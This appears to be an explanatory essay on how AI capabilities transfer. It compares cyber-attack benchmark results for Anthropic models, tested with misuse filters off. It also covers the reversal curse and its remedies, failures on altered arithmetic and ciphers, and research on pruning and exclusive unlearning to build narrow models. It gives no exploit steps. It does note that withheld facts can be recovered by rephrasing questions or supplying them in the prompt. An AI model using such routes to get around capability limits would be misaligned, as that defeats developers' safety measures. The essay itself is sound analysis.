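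CyScenarioBench, made by the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, in several dependent stages, and recover when something goes wrong. Anthropic used nine of its scenarios. Epoch AI lists lower scores than the table does for the other two models (16.6% for Opus 4.8 and 36.7% for Mythos 5), so the 33.7% for Opus 5 is comparable only with the table's figures.

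Anthropic ran these tests with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off, because otherwise the results would have reflected the filters rather than the models' abilities. Sonnet 5, for example, found flaws in 54.5% of the OSS-Fuzz targets with the filters off and scored zero with them on.

Opus 5 scored much higher than Opus 4.8 on all five measures, although Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on security tasks. Its skill at finding flaws rose almost to the level of Mythos 5, while its skill at writing exploits and completing whole attacks rose less. This looks like a partial success for a developer who wants a model that can help repair software but can't attack it.

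### Has finding flaws really drawn level?

The near-tie at finding flaws may be partly due to a ceiling in the test. Mythos Preview found flaws on 76.7% of the OSS-Fuzz targets, Mythos 5 on 80.0% and Mythos 5.1 on 78.7%. The same models wrote 12, 13 and 17 complete exploits, respectively. Since Mythos 5.1 wrote more exploits than Mythos 5 but found slightly fewer flaws, the remaining targets may have little left to find, or the test may give too little time or information to find it. Opus 5 could then be worse than Mythos 5 at finding flaws and still get a similar score.

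Anthropic also cites the Firefox test as evidence that Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are close at finding flaws, because they made at least partial progress in 87.2% and 90.0% of attempts, respectively. But the test gives the model the crashes at the start, so partial progress is better understood as the first stage of writing an exploit. Of the attempts that got at least that far, Opus 4.8 finished 22 out of 172 (13%), Opus 5 finished 131 out of 218 (60%), and Mythos 5 finished 221 out of 225 (98%). The later stages therefore account for almost the whole difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

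Anthropic's documents conflict on one number in the table. According to the Opus 4.8 card, the model found nothing on 61.5% of the OSS-Fuzz targets, so it succeeded on 38.5%. The Sonnet 5 card lists 38.5% as Opus 4.8's failure rate. The Opus 5 card matches the Opus 4.8 card, so the Sonnet 5 card is probably wrong. If it were right, the rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 would be 18 points instead of 41.

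Opus 5 and Mythos 5 produced only 17 complete exploits between them on OSS-Fuzz, so luck could matter. If each exploit were equally likely to come from either model, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 would still happen about one time in twenty. The Firefox gap is much too large to explain by luck. The gap on ExploitBench is smaller than either, with 99 complete exploits for Opus 5 and 132 for Mythos 5. Anthropic also describes Opus 5 as approaching Mythos 5 on a slightly trimmed version of ExploitGym when both have two hours per task, though each model judged whether its own exploits used the intended flaw.

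General improvement doesn't raise every security score, either. Sonnet 5 was better than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, at coding and most other things, and it found flaws on more OSS-Fuzz targets (54.5% against 31.6%). But its score on CyberGym fell from 65.2% to 52.7%. That test has 1,507 tasks, so a fall this large is very unlikely to be chance. Anthropic reports the fall without explaining it. Both tests involve finding a flaw in somebody else's code, yet a developer who had run only one would have wrongly predicted the result of the other.

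### The British government's tests

Another finding in the same card fits poorly with the gap in exploits. Anthropic gave an early version of Opus 5 to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and printed the institute's conclusions verbatim. AISI found that Opus 5 "performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview" on the institute's simulated networks. These are small imitations of an organisation's computers, where the model starts with a foothold and must reach a goal, such as copying protected data.

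AISI tested the models on three networks. On the first, which imitates a company, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts, a rate comparable to that of the two Mythos models. The second is a similar network with some basic defences. No model had completed it. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any other model, but completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models. The third imitates an industrial control system, and only Mythos Preview had completed it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 5 did not complete it, but on average it got further than Mythos 5.

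A model that succeeds in 8 out of 10 attempts might have a true success rate anywhere between about 45% and 97%, so the results from the first network couldn't have revealed a moderate difference between the models. But none of the three networks showed any sign of the large gap found in the Firefox test.

One possible reason is that the networks contain weaknesses common in real organisations, such as outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords. An attacker who can recognise these and follow a long plan may make considerable progress without inventing an exploit for a well-defended browser. The relevant abilities would then be planning and persistence, which Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to train because they also make a model good at office work. CyScenarioBench counts against this explanation, because it also tests long operations and Mythos 5 did clearly better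 on it. AISI also warns that its networks are small and have no defenders who respond to an attack, so success there is weak evidence that a model could attack a well-guarded company.

### Would security training have closed the gap?

Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Claude Opus 5* that avoiding security training explained part of the model's shortfall against Mythos 5 at exploits. Some evidence supports this, since Opus 5 is not generally so far behind. On Anthropic's six automated tests of AI research, Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 on three and came close on a fourth. One test was to speed up an already optimised program for training a language model. Opus 5 made it 14 times faster and Mythos 5 made it 8 times faster. If the two models are about equally good at research engineering but far apart at exploits, something more specific than overall ability may be limiting Opus 5 at exploits.

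But Opus 5 also trailed Mythos 5 on the two remaining research tests, forecasting and writing a compiler, and nobody has suggested that Anthropic withheld training for those tasks. Models of similar overall strength differ from task to task anyway.

A gap confined to complete exploits can also arise from a small difference in general reliability. Suppose that an exploit takes $k$ steps, that a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and that a single failure ruins the attempt. The success rate is then

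$$p^k.$$

If an exploit takes 20 steps, the three Firefox scores in the table correspond to a reliability per step of 88.6% for Opus 4.8, 96.8% for Opus 5 and 99.4% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 would then be less than three points apart on a test of single steps, but 36 points apart on complete exploits. The choice of 20 is arbitrary, and real models can notice a mistake and go back. But the calculation shows how two models can score similarly on easy parts of a task and far apart on the whole task, even if their developer trained them on the same things.

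A more serious problem is that the missing training can explain the gap only if Mythos 5 had such training, and Anthropic has said that Mythos Preview, from the same line, did not. Mythos Preview wrote working Firefox exploits in 70.8% of attempts, against 52.4% for Opus 5, and 12 complete exploits on OSS-Fuzz, against 4. If Anthropic's statements about both models are accurate, neither had security training, so these gaps must have another cause. Size is an obvious candidate, though Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models.

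Mythos 5 might still have had training that Mythos Preview lacked. It scored 88.4% on Firefox, well above Mythos Preview, but produced only one more complete exploit on OSS-Fuzz. Even if it did have extra training, that wouldn't explain the part of the gap that Mythos Preview had already opened.

### The dispute over Mythos

Some people doubt that the Mythos security skills were a by-product. Beren Millidge, a researcher who trains language models, suspected soon after the April announcement that Mythos Preview was the first model to undergo serious reinforcement learning on attacking and defending computer systems. He calls this highly speculative and says he has no inside information.

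His main argument is that security suits reinforcement learning almost perfectly. Checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one, so a program can do the scoring. Models can practise on the enormous variety of open-source software online. Anthropic already had systems that let models write and run code safely, and it had been testing its models' security skills for years, so it could have turned those tests into training exercises with little extra work.

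He also points to the uneven gains in Mythos Preview's scores, which improved enormously in security, substantially in software engineering and less in most other areas. In his experience, pretraining a bigger model produces broad, modest gains, while a sudden leap in a single skill usually means somebody has trained for it. His examples are the recent leaps in olympiad mathematics and competitive programming.

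The leap in exploits shows up in Epoch AI's review, which combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them about exploits, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, compared with about three months for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model at the time, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, had already run several AI tools over it. Mythos Preview found one more minor flaw and raised four false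 alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, which makes Opus 5's high score on the same skill less surprising.

The review doesn't examine how Anthropic trained the model, and either account could explain a jump above the trend in security. Millidge would expect one from targeted training. It would also occur if Mythos Preview were unusually strong in general and exploit tests magnified the difference in the way the calculation above suggests. Older models scored close to zero on these tests, which left far more room for improvement than a test on which they already scored 80%.

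The Opus 5 results are evidence against Millidge's rule that a sudden leap means targeted training. Opus 5 was released eight weeks after Opus 4.8, with a Firefox score six times as high and 99 complete exploits on ExploitBench, up from 2. If Anthropic did leave security tasks out of training, such a leap can happen without them. But someone who doubts the company's account of Mythos has no particular reason to trust its account of Opus 5, and no outside body has published a check of either. AISI tested the models' abilities but didn't report on their training.

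Millidge also predicted that other developers could reach similar skills within about a year by training existing open models on security tasks. If one of them does so and publishes the method, that will show that targeted training is enough to produce such skills, but not whether Anthropic used it.

### What "not trained on security" leaves in

Both accounts could be partly true, because it is unclear where security training begins. A model that learns software engineering by reinforcement learning will fix thousands of bugs in real programs, and some of those bugs are vulnerabilities. A company could call all of this code training and truthfully say that it hadn't explicitly trained the model for security, even though the model had a lot of relevant practice.

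A model trained without security tasks can still learn about security from the text in its training data. Opus 5 was trained on the public internet, which is full of vulnerability reports and security lectures, and Anthropic mentions no attempt to remove them. Its training data also included text written by other models, which Anthropic doesn't name. If Mythos wrote some of that text, Opus 5 could have learned habits from it that are useful for exploits, though there is no direct evidence of this.

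A fair test would train two copies of one pretrained model with the same data and methods, except that one copy would also practise security tasks. The difference in their security scores would show how much the practice adds, and the other copy's score would show how much skill the model has without it. Nobody has published such a comparison for models of this strength. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may differ in size, data and method, so comparing their scores can't replace this test.

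Anthropic released Opus 5 with filters against misuse rather than relying on its lack of security training to make it safe. Sonnet 5 had received the same lighter filters as Opus 4.8, but the company judged that Opus 5 came close enough to Mythos 5 in some respects to need filters much like those on Fable 5. The Opus 5 filters block requests for exploits and most other help with attacks. The main exception is searching source code for vulnerabilities, which Anthropic allows for every user because programmers need it to secure their own software.

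## Facts learned in one direction and other failures to transfer

In mathematics and security, models improved at tasks that apparently nobody had trained them for. But a model can also learn a fact, answer questions about it, and then fail a question that most people would consider the same as one it answered.

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known example, in which a language model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn that B is A. This failure arose by accident from ordinary training, which shows that a capability can be this narrow even when no one has tried to make it so.

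### Invented people

The main experiment used fictitious people, so the models couldn't have learned about them in pretraining. GPT-4 generated names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The training sentences always put the name before the description for 30 of these people, and after it for another 30. A third set of facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models could learn that such sentences can be reversed. Each fact had 30 paraphrases per order.

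Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on all of this, then tested it on the first two groups with new wordings. The scores are the percentages of answers that the largest version, with 175 billion weights, got exactly right.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

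The 50.0 is lower than the 96.7 partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

A model that scores zero could still have learned something, if training had made the correct name more likely without making it the model's first choice. To check, the researchers gave models the description and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They did this for four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, and found no significant difference. In eleven of the twelve runs, the correct name was slightly less likely than the random one.

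More data didn't help. A small GPT-3 model trained on 40,000 documents still scored zero in reverse. The problem also extended beyond names to instructions. Llama models trained on instructions of the form "answer this question with this answer" followed them more than 80% of the time, but succeeded less than 7% of the time when the instruction mentioned the answer before the question.

### Celebrities and their parents

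Berglund and colleagues also tested for the effect with facts about real people. They asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities from the film database IMDb. It answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then gave it the parent and asked for a child. GPT-4 named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but failed to name him when asked for her son.

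This test is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, in which the researchers controlled the training text about each person. The test used only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in one direction, so accuracy was likely to fall somewhat in the other. The parents are also much more obscure than their children, and a question that starts from a parent's name may be harder just because the name is obscure. GPT-4 may also have learned to withhold details about private individuals, though Llama models without such training showed the same pattern.

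### Why next-word prediction stores a fact one way

When a model trains on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", the loss on the title depends on the probability of the title given the name. Training changes the weights so that the model gives the title a higher probability after the name. No part of the loss depends on the probability of the name given the title, because the model had to predict the name before it saw the title. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update adds information about the film to the model's representation of Barrington, but doesn't add information about Barrington to its representation of the film.

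Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, make this precise for some very simple models. In the simplest case, the model is a square table of numbers $\Theta$ with a row and a column for every word, and the probability that word $j$ follows word $i$ is

$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{e^{\Theta_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{\Theta_{ik}}}.$$

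Training on "$i$, then $j$" raises $\Theta_{ij}$ and lowers the other entries in row $i$. The reverse question depends only on row $j$, which doesn't change. The gradients for the two directions are therefore nonzero in different rows, so their dot product $g_A \cdot g_B$, which determines how much one task gains from a training step on the other, is exactly zero.

In a real network, words share weights, so the product needn't be exactly zero. Zhu and colleagues allow for some sharing by representing each word as a long list of random numbers. They train this model on many pairs in both orders and on one pair in the forward order only. If $L$ is the training loss and $L^{\text{rev}}$ is the loss on the missing reverse question, then at every time $t$, with high probability,

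$$\frac{L^{\text{rev}}(t)}{L^{\text{rev}}(0)} \ge \left(\frac{L(t)}{L(0)}\right)^{\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ can be as small as one likes if the lists are long enough. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, training could cut the loss on the training data to a thousandth of its starting value and the reverse loss would still be at least 93% of what it was. Seeing all the other pairs in both orders doesn't rescue the missing one. The proof doesn't cover full-sized language models, but experiments on small networks with several layers gave similar results.

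These models use almost entirely separate mechanisms for a fact and its reverse, though the two seem at least as closely related as driving red cars and driving blue ones. A model must store the reverse as an additional association, and ordinary training never rewards it for doing so.

Models also shouldn't learn to reverse every statement. Zhu and colleagues point out that a loss that treated both orders alike might teach a model to write "tall is John" after reading "John is tall". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always produce a valid inference. A fair test has to change the relation as well as the order, for instance from "parent of" to "child of".

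### Training that closes the gap

If the model fails because it is never trained to make the reverse prediction, a natural remedy is to add that training. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once as written and once backwards. One version reverses the order of the words but keeps names intact, so a sentence about Tom Cruise's birth begins with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and ends with "Cruise". Another cuts the text into chunks of random length and reverses the order of the chunks.

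They fine-tuned a Llama model with 7 billion weights on invented celebrities, using each method, and asked the reverse questions.

| Fine-tuning text | Asked for the name | Asked for the description |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Ordinary and backwards, names intact | 89.7 | 6.0 |
| Ordinary and backwards, random chunks | 99.0 | 70.0 |

The second method fails on descriptions because it teaches the model to follow a name with the description written backwards instead of as an ordinary sentence. Random chunks can be long enough to keep a whole description in order.

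Training on reversed text has limits even for names. In a test with artificial biographies, a model trained this way could name a person from six details 99.8% of the time, but never from the date of birth alone. Golovneva and colleagues think the model had tied the name to all the details together, so one detail wasn't enough to retrieve it.

Other training objectives also help. According to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained partly to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored zero. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues report that changing only the training data raised a small model's score from near zero to 50%.

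*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied two kinds of training that hide some of the words and make the model recover them, and found little sign that they teach a model the general idea that facts can be reversed. On reverse questions about invented celebrities, the two methods scored 86.4% and 45.0%. When the researchers repeated the training without ever hiding the name that the reverse question would ask for, both scores fell to zero.

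Inside the successful models, a fact and its reverse produced patterns of numbers about as far apart as those of some pairs of different facts. A simple classifier, given the difference between two patterns, had trouble telling whether they came from a fact and its reverse or from a fact and certain other facts. This suggests that the models had stored a fact and its reverse separately, though the classifier could have missed a more complicated link between them. The remedies therefore seem to work by training the models directly on the second task, and they provide little evidence that the first task transfers to it.

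### The same fact in the prompt

Models that fail to reverse a fact they learned in training can almost always reverse it when it is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 a statement about an invented person and asked for it in the other order. Every size of the model scored at least 96% in both directions, including one with 350 million weights.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) more systematically compared the two ways of learning in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model answered the reverse questions almost perfectly when the whole invented-celebrity dataset was in its prompt, but scored near zero after being fine-tuned on the same data.

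That score of zero is worse than chance, since the test compared the probabilities of four names and guessing would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model had learned which names tend to come at the end of a training sentence, and it always gave those names higher probabilities. The correct answers to the reverse questions were names that had only come at the beginning.

Lampinen and colleagues attribute the gap to different inductive biases, meaning that in-context learning and fine-tuning tend to generalise differently from the same information. A more concrete explanation is that a model with the statement in its prompt can work out the connection after it has seen the question, by finding the description and copying the name near it. Fine-tuning has to store the fact before the model sees the question, and it stores the form that lowers the loss on the training sentence.

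The researchers then used the model's ability to work with facts in its prompt to improve its fine-tuning. Gemini wrote rephrasings and reversals of each training sentence, and the researchers added these to the training data. After fine-tuning on the larger dataset, the model answered the reverse questions about as well as it did with the facts in its prompt. The original sentences already implied all the new ones, but the model had to be trained on the implications explicitly.

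Fine-tuning alone did somewhat better when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. One dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. After training on the equivalent of "birds include eagles", the model did better than chance on the equivalent of "eagles are a type of bird". It may have inferred this from other statements in the data, such as "eagles have wings". Real facts usually have many related facts like these, so withholding one direction of a fact may not stop a model from inferring it.

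Learning from the prompt doesn't always work better than fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on artificial languages with precise grammatical rules. Fine-tuning did better on new strings like those in the training data, and the two methods did equally well on strings of a different kind. The large gap that Lampinen and colleagues found may be specific to facts and deductions.

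### Reverse questions for newer models

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers showed it the passage up to the missing name and asked it to continue. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. The researchers then asked about each fact without the passage, in the order Wikipedia used and in reverse.

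When GPT-5 answered without deliberating first, it recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the original order and 74% in reverse. With deliberation, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. Recall fell more for rare facts than for reversed ones. Without deliberation, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6% of its stored facts from the most popular pages and 63.3% of those from the least popular.

The two tests aren't comparable, so the drop from a 97-point gap to a 9-point gap doesn't show that newer models learn differently. The web probably states many Wikipedia facts in both orders, so a newer model may do well because it was trained on both. Repeating the experiment with invented people would test whether newer models do learn differently. The newest models in the study are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and no comparable test of later models seems to have appeared.

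Calderon and colleagues doubt that the reversal curse is a failure to store the connection in both directions. On multiple-choice questions, the models did at least about as well in reverse as in the original order, so the researchers conclude that the connection is stored but hard to retrieve. This doesn't quite follow, because a model that is shown four possible names can recall what it knows about each person, which needs only the forward direction. Lampinen and colleagues also used four options but never showed them to the model, and in that test the fine-tuned model failed completely.

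Deliberation may help in a similar way, by letting the model suggest candidates and check them. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) offers two other explanations: producing more text gives the model more computation before it answers, whatever the text contains, and mentioning related facts can help it recall the right one.

### Unusual arithmetic and rare ciphers

Two studies from 2023 found comparable gaps in skills. *Reasoning or Reciting?* tested whether models that could add two-digit numbers in ordinary base 10 could also add them in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a carry happens at nine instead of ten, so 75 + 48 is 134 instead of 123. The method is otherwise the one children learn at school. To make sure the models understood the notation, the researchers also asked them which number comes next in each base.

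*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) summarizes findings that models performed consistently and substantially worse on unfamiliar versions of tasks. This suggests that the models had learned base-10 addition as a habit rather than a general method, but a failure on an altered task can also come from one weak sub-skill. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) examined letter-pattern puzzles in which other researchers had changed the usual alphabet. GPT-4 did badly on these until it could run code to count positions, and then it did about as well as people, which suggests that its earlier errors came from miscounting rather than from a failure to work out the patterns.

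Researchers still use the arithmetic test. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) includes addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16 among its tasks. But the 2023 results come from models several generations old, so they aren't a reliable measure of what current models can do.

The second study, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), tested GPT-4 on ciphers that shift every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The most familiar, rot-13, shifts letters by 13 places and is about 60 times more common in internet text than rot-2, which shifts them by two. A person who can undo one shift can undo the other, and would probably find a shift of two easier. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, if they don't come, so be it" from rot-13, but it decoded the rot-2 version of the same sentence as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it."

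Most of the mistaken output is plausible English, so GPT-4 seems to have combined a partial decoding with a guess about what people usually write. It made the same kind of mistake with rot-13 when the message was odd enough. In one sentence, it decoded the name "Annathon" as "Annabeth" and "Copyright Users" as "Prophetic Users".

A follow-up, *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), tested all 25 possible shifts on words ranging from likely to unlikely. Models did significantly better when they worked through the message in steps before answering. So at least part of the gap came from asking for the answer at once, and the models had more of the general method than their immediate answers suggested.

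### Gaps that nobody chose

These failures disprove the strongest version of the claim, that a system can never learn one task without also learning its close relatives. GPT-3 learned to name a film from its director without getting measurably better at naming the director from the film.

But it would be hard to turn this into a safety measure. The gaps depend on how often and in what form something appears in the training data, and a developer who trains on the web has little control over either. Even if the developer removed every sentence that states a fact in the unwanted order, the model would still learn it in the other order. Someone who wanted to know whose mother Mary Lee Pfeiffer is could ask the model for the mother of each film star on a list, or ask it to reason before answering. They could also find the fact elsewhere and put it in the prompt. Attempts to withhold hazardous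 biology from models have this last problem too.

Gaps in skills look even less dependable than gaps in facts. A model that can count through the alphabet already has what it needs for rot-2 and may only need to write out the steps, but one that has never seen the reverse of an isolated fact may have nothing to retrieve, however long it reasons.

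## Attempts to train a network for one narrow task

Developers want to choose where the gaps in a system's abilities fall, so accidental gaps are of little use to them. The obvious way to choose is to train a network on one task and nothing else. This works for some tasks, such as driving, where developers don't train the network on web text first. But the strongest systems in most fields are now general models, and a company that wants a specialist in mathematics usually fine-tunes a general model.

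In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) asked whether using general networks for narrow tasks is necessary or just convenient. (Tegmark's political case for tool AI assumes that people can build useful systems without AGI.) The researchers studied two possible obstacles to building narrow networks. A network may be unable to learn some skills if it trains only on them, and a skill inside a general network may not be confined to parts that can be cleanly separated from the rest.

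### A hard task built from easy ones

Michaud and colleagues used an artificial puzzle called sparse parity so that they could control exactly how tasks depend on each other. The network receives a string of zeros and ones. A few fixed positions determine the answer, and the network has to learn which ones. The answer is 1 if those positions hold an odd number of ones and 0 if they hold an even number.

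The compositional version has several such tasks, each with its own positions, and extra digits that act as switches to show which task to do. If two switches are on, the network has to count the ones in both sets of positions together.

| Switches on | Positions that count | Digits there | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st, 4th | 1, 1 | 0 |
| B | 6th, 7th | 0, 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1st, 4th, 6th, 7th | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 |

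The combined answer is 1 whenever exactly one of the separate answers is 1, so a network that can already do A and B only has to compare the two results.

The main experiment used strings of 64 digits, four easy tasks that each used four positions, and one hard task that combined all sixteen of those positions. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks, with different random starting weights, on an even mixture of the easy tasks and the hard one. Of these, 27 learned the hard task within 2 billion examples, typically needing no more than 200 million. Another 40 networks trained on the hard task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples.

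The hard task is difficult to learn alone because training proceeds by small improvements, and finding only some of the right positions brings almost no improvement. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still gets half its answers wrong, because the digit it ignores changes the answer half the time. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, while an easy task has only 635,376 possible sets of positions. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer of the network learns the four easy tasks and the second layer combines their answers.

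Combining the answers to the easy tasks in a second layer can't be the whole explanation, because 19 out of 40 networks with a single hidden layer still learned the hard task from the mixture, though more slowly. Widening the single layer until the network had as many weights as the two-layer version didn't help, and only 16 out of 40 succeeded. Depth is useful, but the easy tasks also help in some way that nobody has explained.

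All the added tasks were components of the hard one, so the experiment gives no reason to think that a narrow skill needs *unrelated* training. It does suggest that a developer who wants a skill may have to accept its components too. For example, if a model can't learn to repair software flaws without first learning to find them, nobody can train a model that repairs flaws but can't find them. The components don't depend on the full skill, however, since the networks learned the easy tasks first and for part of their training could do only those.

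Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle fairly contrived and don't claim that real tasks depend on each other so strongly. With most real skills, partial success is still useful, as when a half-correct translation is better than none.

### Cutting a skill out of a trained network

If a developer has to train broadly, the next idea is to cut the network down afterwards. Pruning removes neurons, the small units that each add up weighted inputs and pass on a result. Michaud and colleagues gave each neuron $g$ a score for how much the average loss on the wanted task changed without it,

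$$s_g = \left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{with } g} - L_{\text{without } g}\right]\right|,$$

and then removed neurons in order, starting with the lowest score.

Researchers tried pruning networks trained on two families of puzzles with no positions in common. Each family had three easy tasks and one that combined them. The aim was to keep the first family's combined task and lose the second's. Pruning would do this automatically if each family had its own neurons, but some neurons had high scores for tasks in both families.

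The researchers pruned each network as far as they could while still being able to restore 98% accuracy on the wanted task with a little retraining. Then they ran a relearning test, checking whether a little retraining would also restore the unwanted task, and often it partly did. About 1,000 training steps are too few to learn such a task from nothing, so some of the unwanted skill must have survived in the remaining neurons. In other networks, which differed only in size or random starting weights, the unwanted task was gone, so whether the two unrelated tasks became entangled was partly a matter of luck.

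A different kind of training removed the luck. Before pruning, Michaud and colleagues trained the network for another 10,000 steps on the wanted task only, and added a penalty called the group lasso to the loss:

$$L + \lambda \sum_g \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}.$$

The inner sum runs over the weights $\theta_i$ attached to neuron $g$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root keeps the pressure constant as the weights shrink, so a neuron that contributes nothing to the wanted task loses all its weights. A penalty on the squares alone would weaken instead. After this treatment, the unwanted task didn't come back at any level of pruning.

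This fits Drexler's argument that pressure to save resources makes a system narrower. But it is the easy case, because the two families shared no positions and the wanted task could do without everything the other one used. The experiment didn't include a pair of tasks with shared components, which would be closer to Yudkowsky's red and blue cars. (Other researchers try to prevent entanglement from the start by training each subject into its own part of the network.)

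### Pruning compared with distillation

Michaud and colleagues also compared pruning with two other ways of making small specialized networks on more natural tasks. One was training a small network from scratch. The other was distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one. These probabilities carry more information than the right answers alone because they also show how much probability the larger network assigns to each wrong answer.

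The first task was to recognise handwritten even digits. The general network had two layers of 1,200 neurons and recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy. Each specialist had to reach 97% on the even digits. For a given size, pruning the general network took fewer training examples than distillation or training from scratch. Pruning also produced smaller specialists, as neither of the other methods could reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

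The second task was to predict the text of Python programs. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, and retrained the remaining weights on Python. This method needed much less new data to reach a given loss at a given size than training from scratch or distilling a larger Llama model. The comparison leaves out the enormous amount of text used to train Llama originally. A developer who already has the general model can ignore that data, but the pruned model still depends on broad training.

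After enough retraining, it made little difference which parts of Llama the researchers had removed. Versions pruned at random and by score both reached a loss of about 1.30. If Llama had separate neurons for Python, random pruning should have destroyed many of them and done more lasting damage. Inaccurate scores may partly explain this result, though. Switching off every component in turn would have taken too long, so the researchers estimated the scores from gradients. The estimates correlated well with the true effects of switching components off for neurons (0.80), but hardly at all for the other components they removed (0.05).

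Michaud and colleagues didn't test the digit and Python specialists on other tasks, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The pruned Llama may have lost its ability in French and chemistry, or it may have kept enough to recover both quickly. These results therefore show how to make a small specialist efficiently, but not whether it is narrow.

### Keeping one subject and forgetting the rest

Unlearning normally starts from a set of examples to forget, but a developer can't list every harmful request in advance. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) instead specify what to keep and try to make the model forget everything else. They also tested what else the resulting specialists could do.

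Their method uses text that the model writes itself, as a rough sample of everything it knows. The model invents a user's request and then a reply, with settings that make the text unusually varied. Training on 40,000 of these samples pushes the model towards giving every possible next token the same probability. At the same time, it trains normally on the subject to be kept. The combined loss is

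$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right],$$

where $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability the model gives to text $x$, and $D_{\text{retain}}$ is the data on the kept subject. The first term falls as the model becomes less certain about its own text, and the second falls as it gets better at predicting the kept data. Self-written text worked better for forgetting than samples from Wikipedia or from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text.

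The resulting model produces strings of unconnected words when asked about a forgotten subject. Sasaki and colleagues added a check that detects nearly uniform probabilities and prints a fixed refusal instead.

They tried the method on four small open models, keeping either medicine or mathematics. The largest was OLMo-2-7B, with 7 billion weights. When they kept medicine, its average on four sets of medical questions fell from 50.6 to 47.5. A copy that had only trained on the medical data scored 48.0, so the forgetting itself lowered the average by only 0.5 points. The table shows the same model's scores on other subjects. The last column, calculated from the scores, is the share of the above-chance score that remained.

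| Test | Chance | Before | After | Above-chance score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 50 | 77.3 | 64.2 | 52% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 76.3 | 47.9 | 45% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 25 | 59.6 | 35.4 | 30% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25 | 46.2 | 30.1 | 24% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 0 | 71.3 | 0.4 | 1% |
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 25 | 44.2 | 23.1 | none |

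The models lost almost all of their ability in arithmetic but kept nearly half of their ability in easy school science. Many of the questions they could still handle were close to medicine, such as what genes are made of, why photosynthesis supports most food webs, and which music might help someone fall asleep. Sasaki and colleagues found that the models represent such questions internally much as they represent medical ones, so training to keep medical ability also protects the ability to answer these questions. The models could also still handle a request for an apology email to a customer, which has little to do with medicine.

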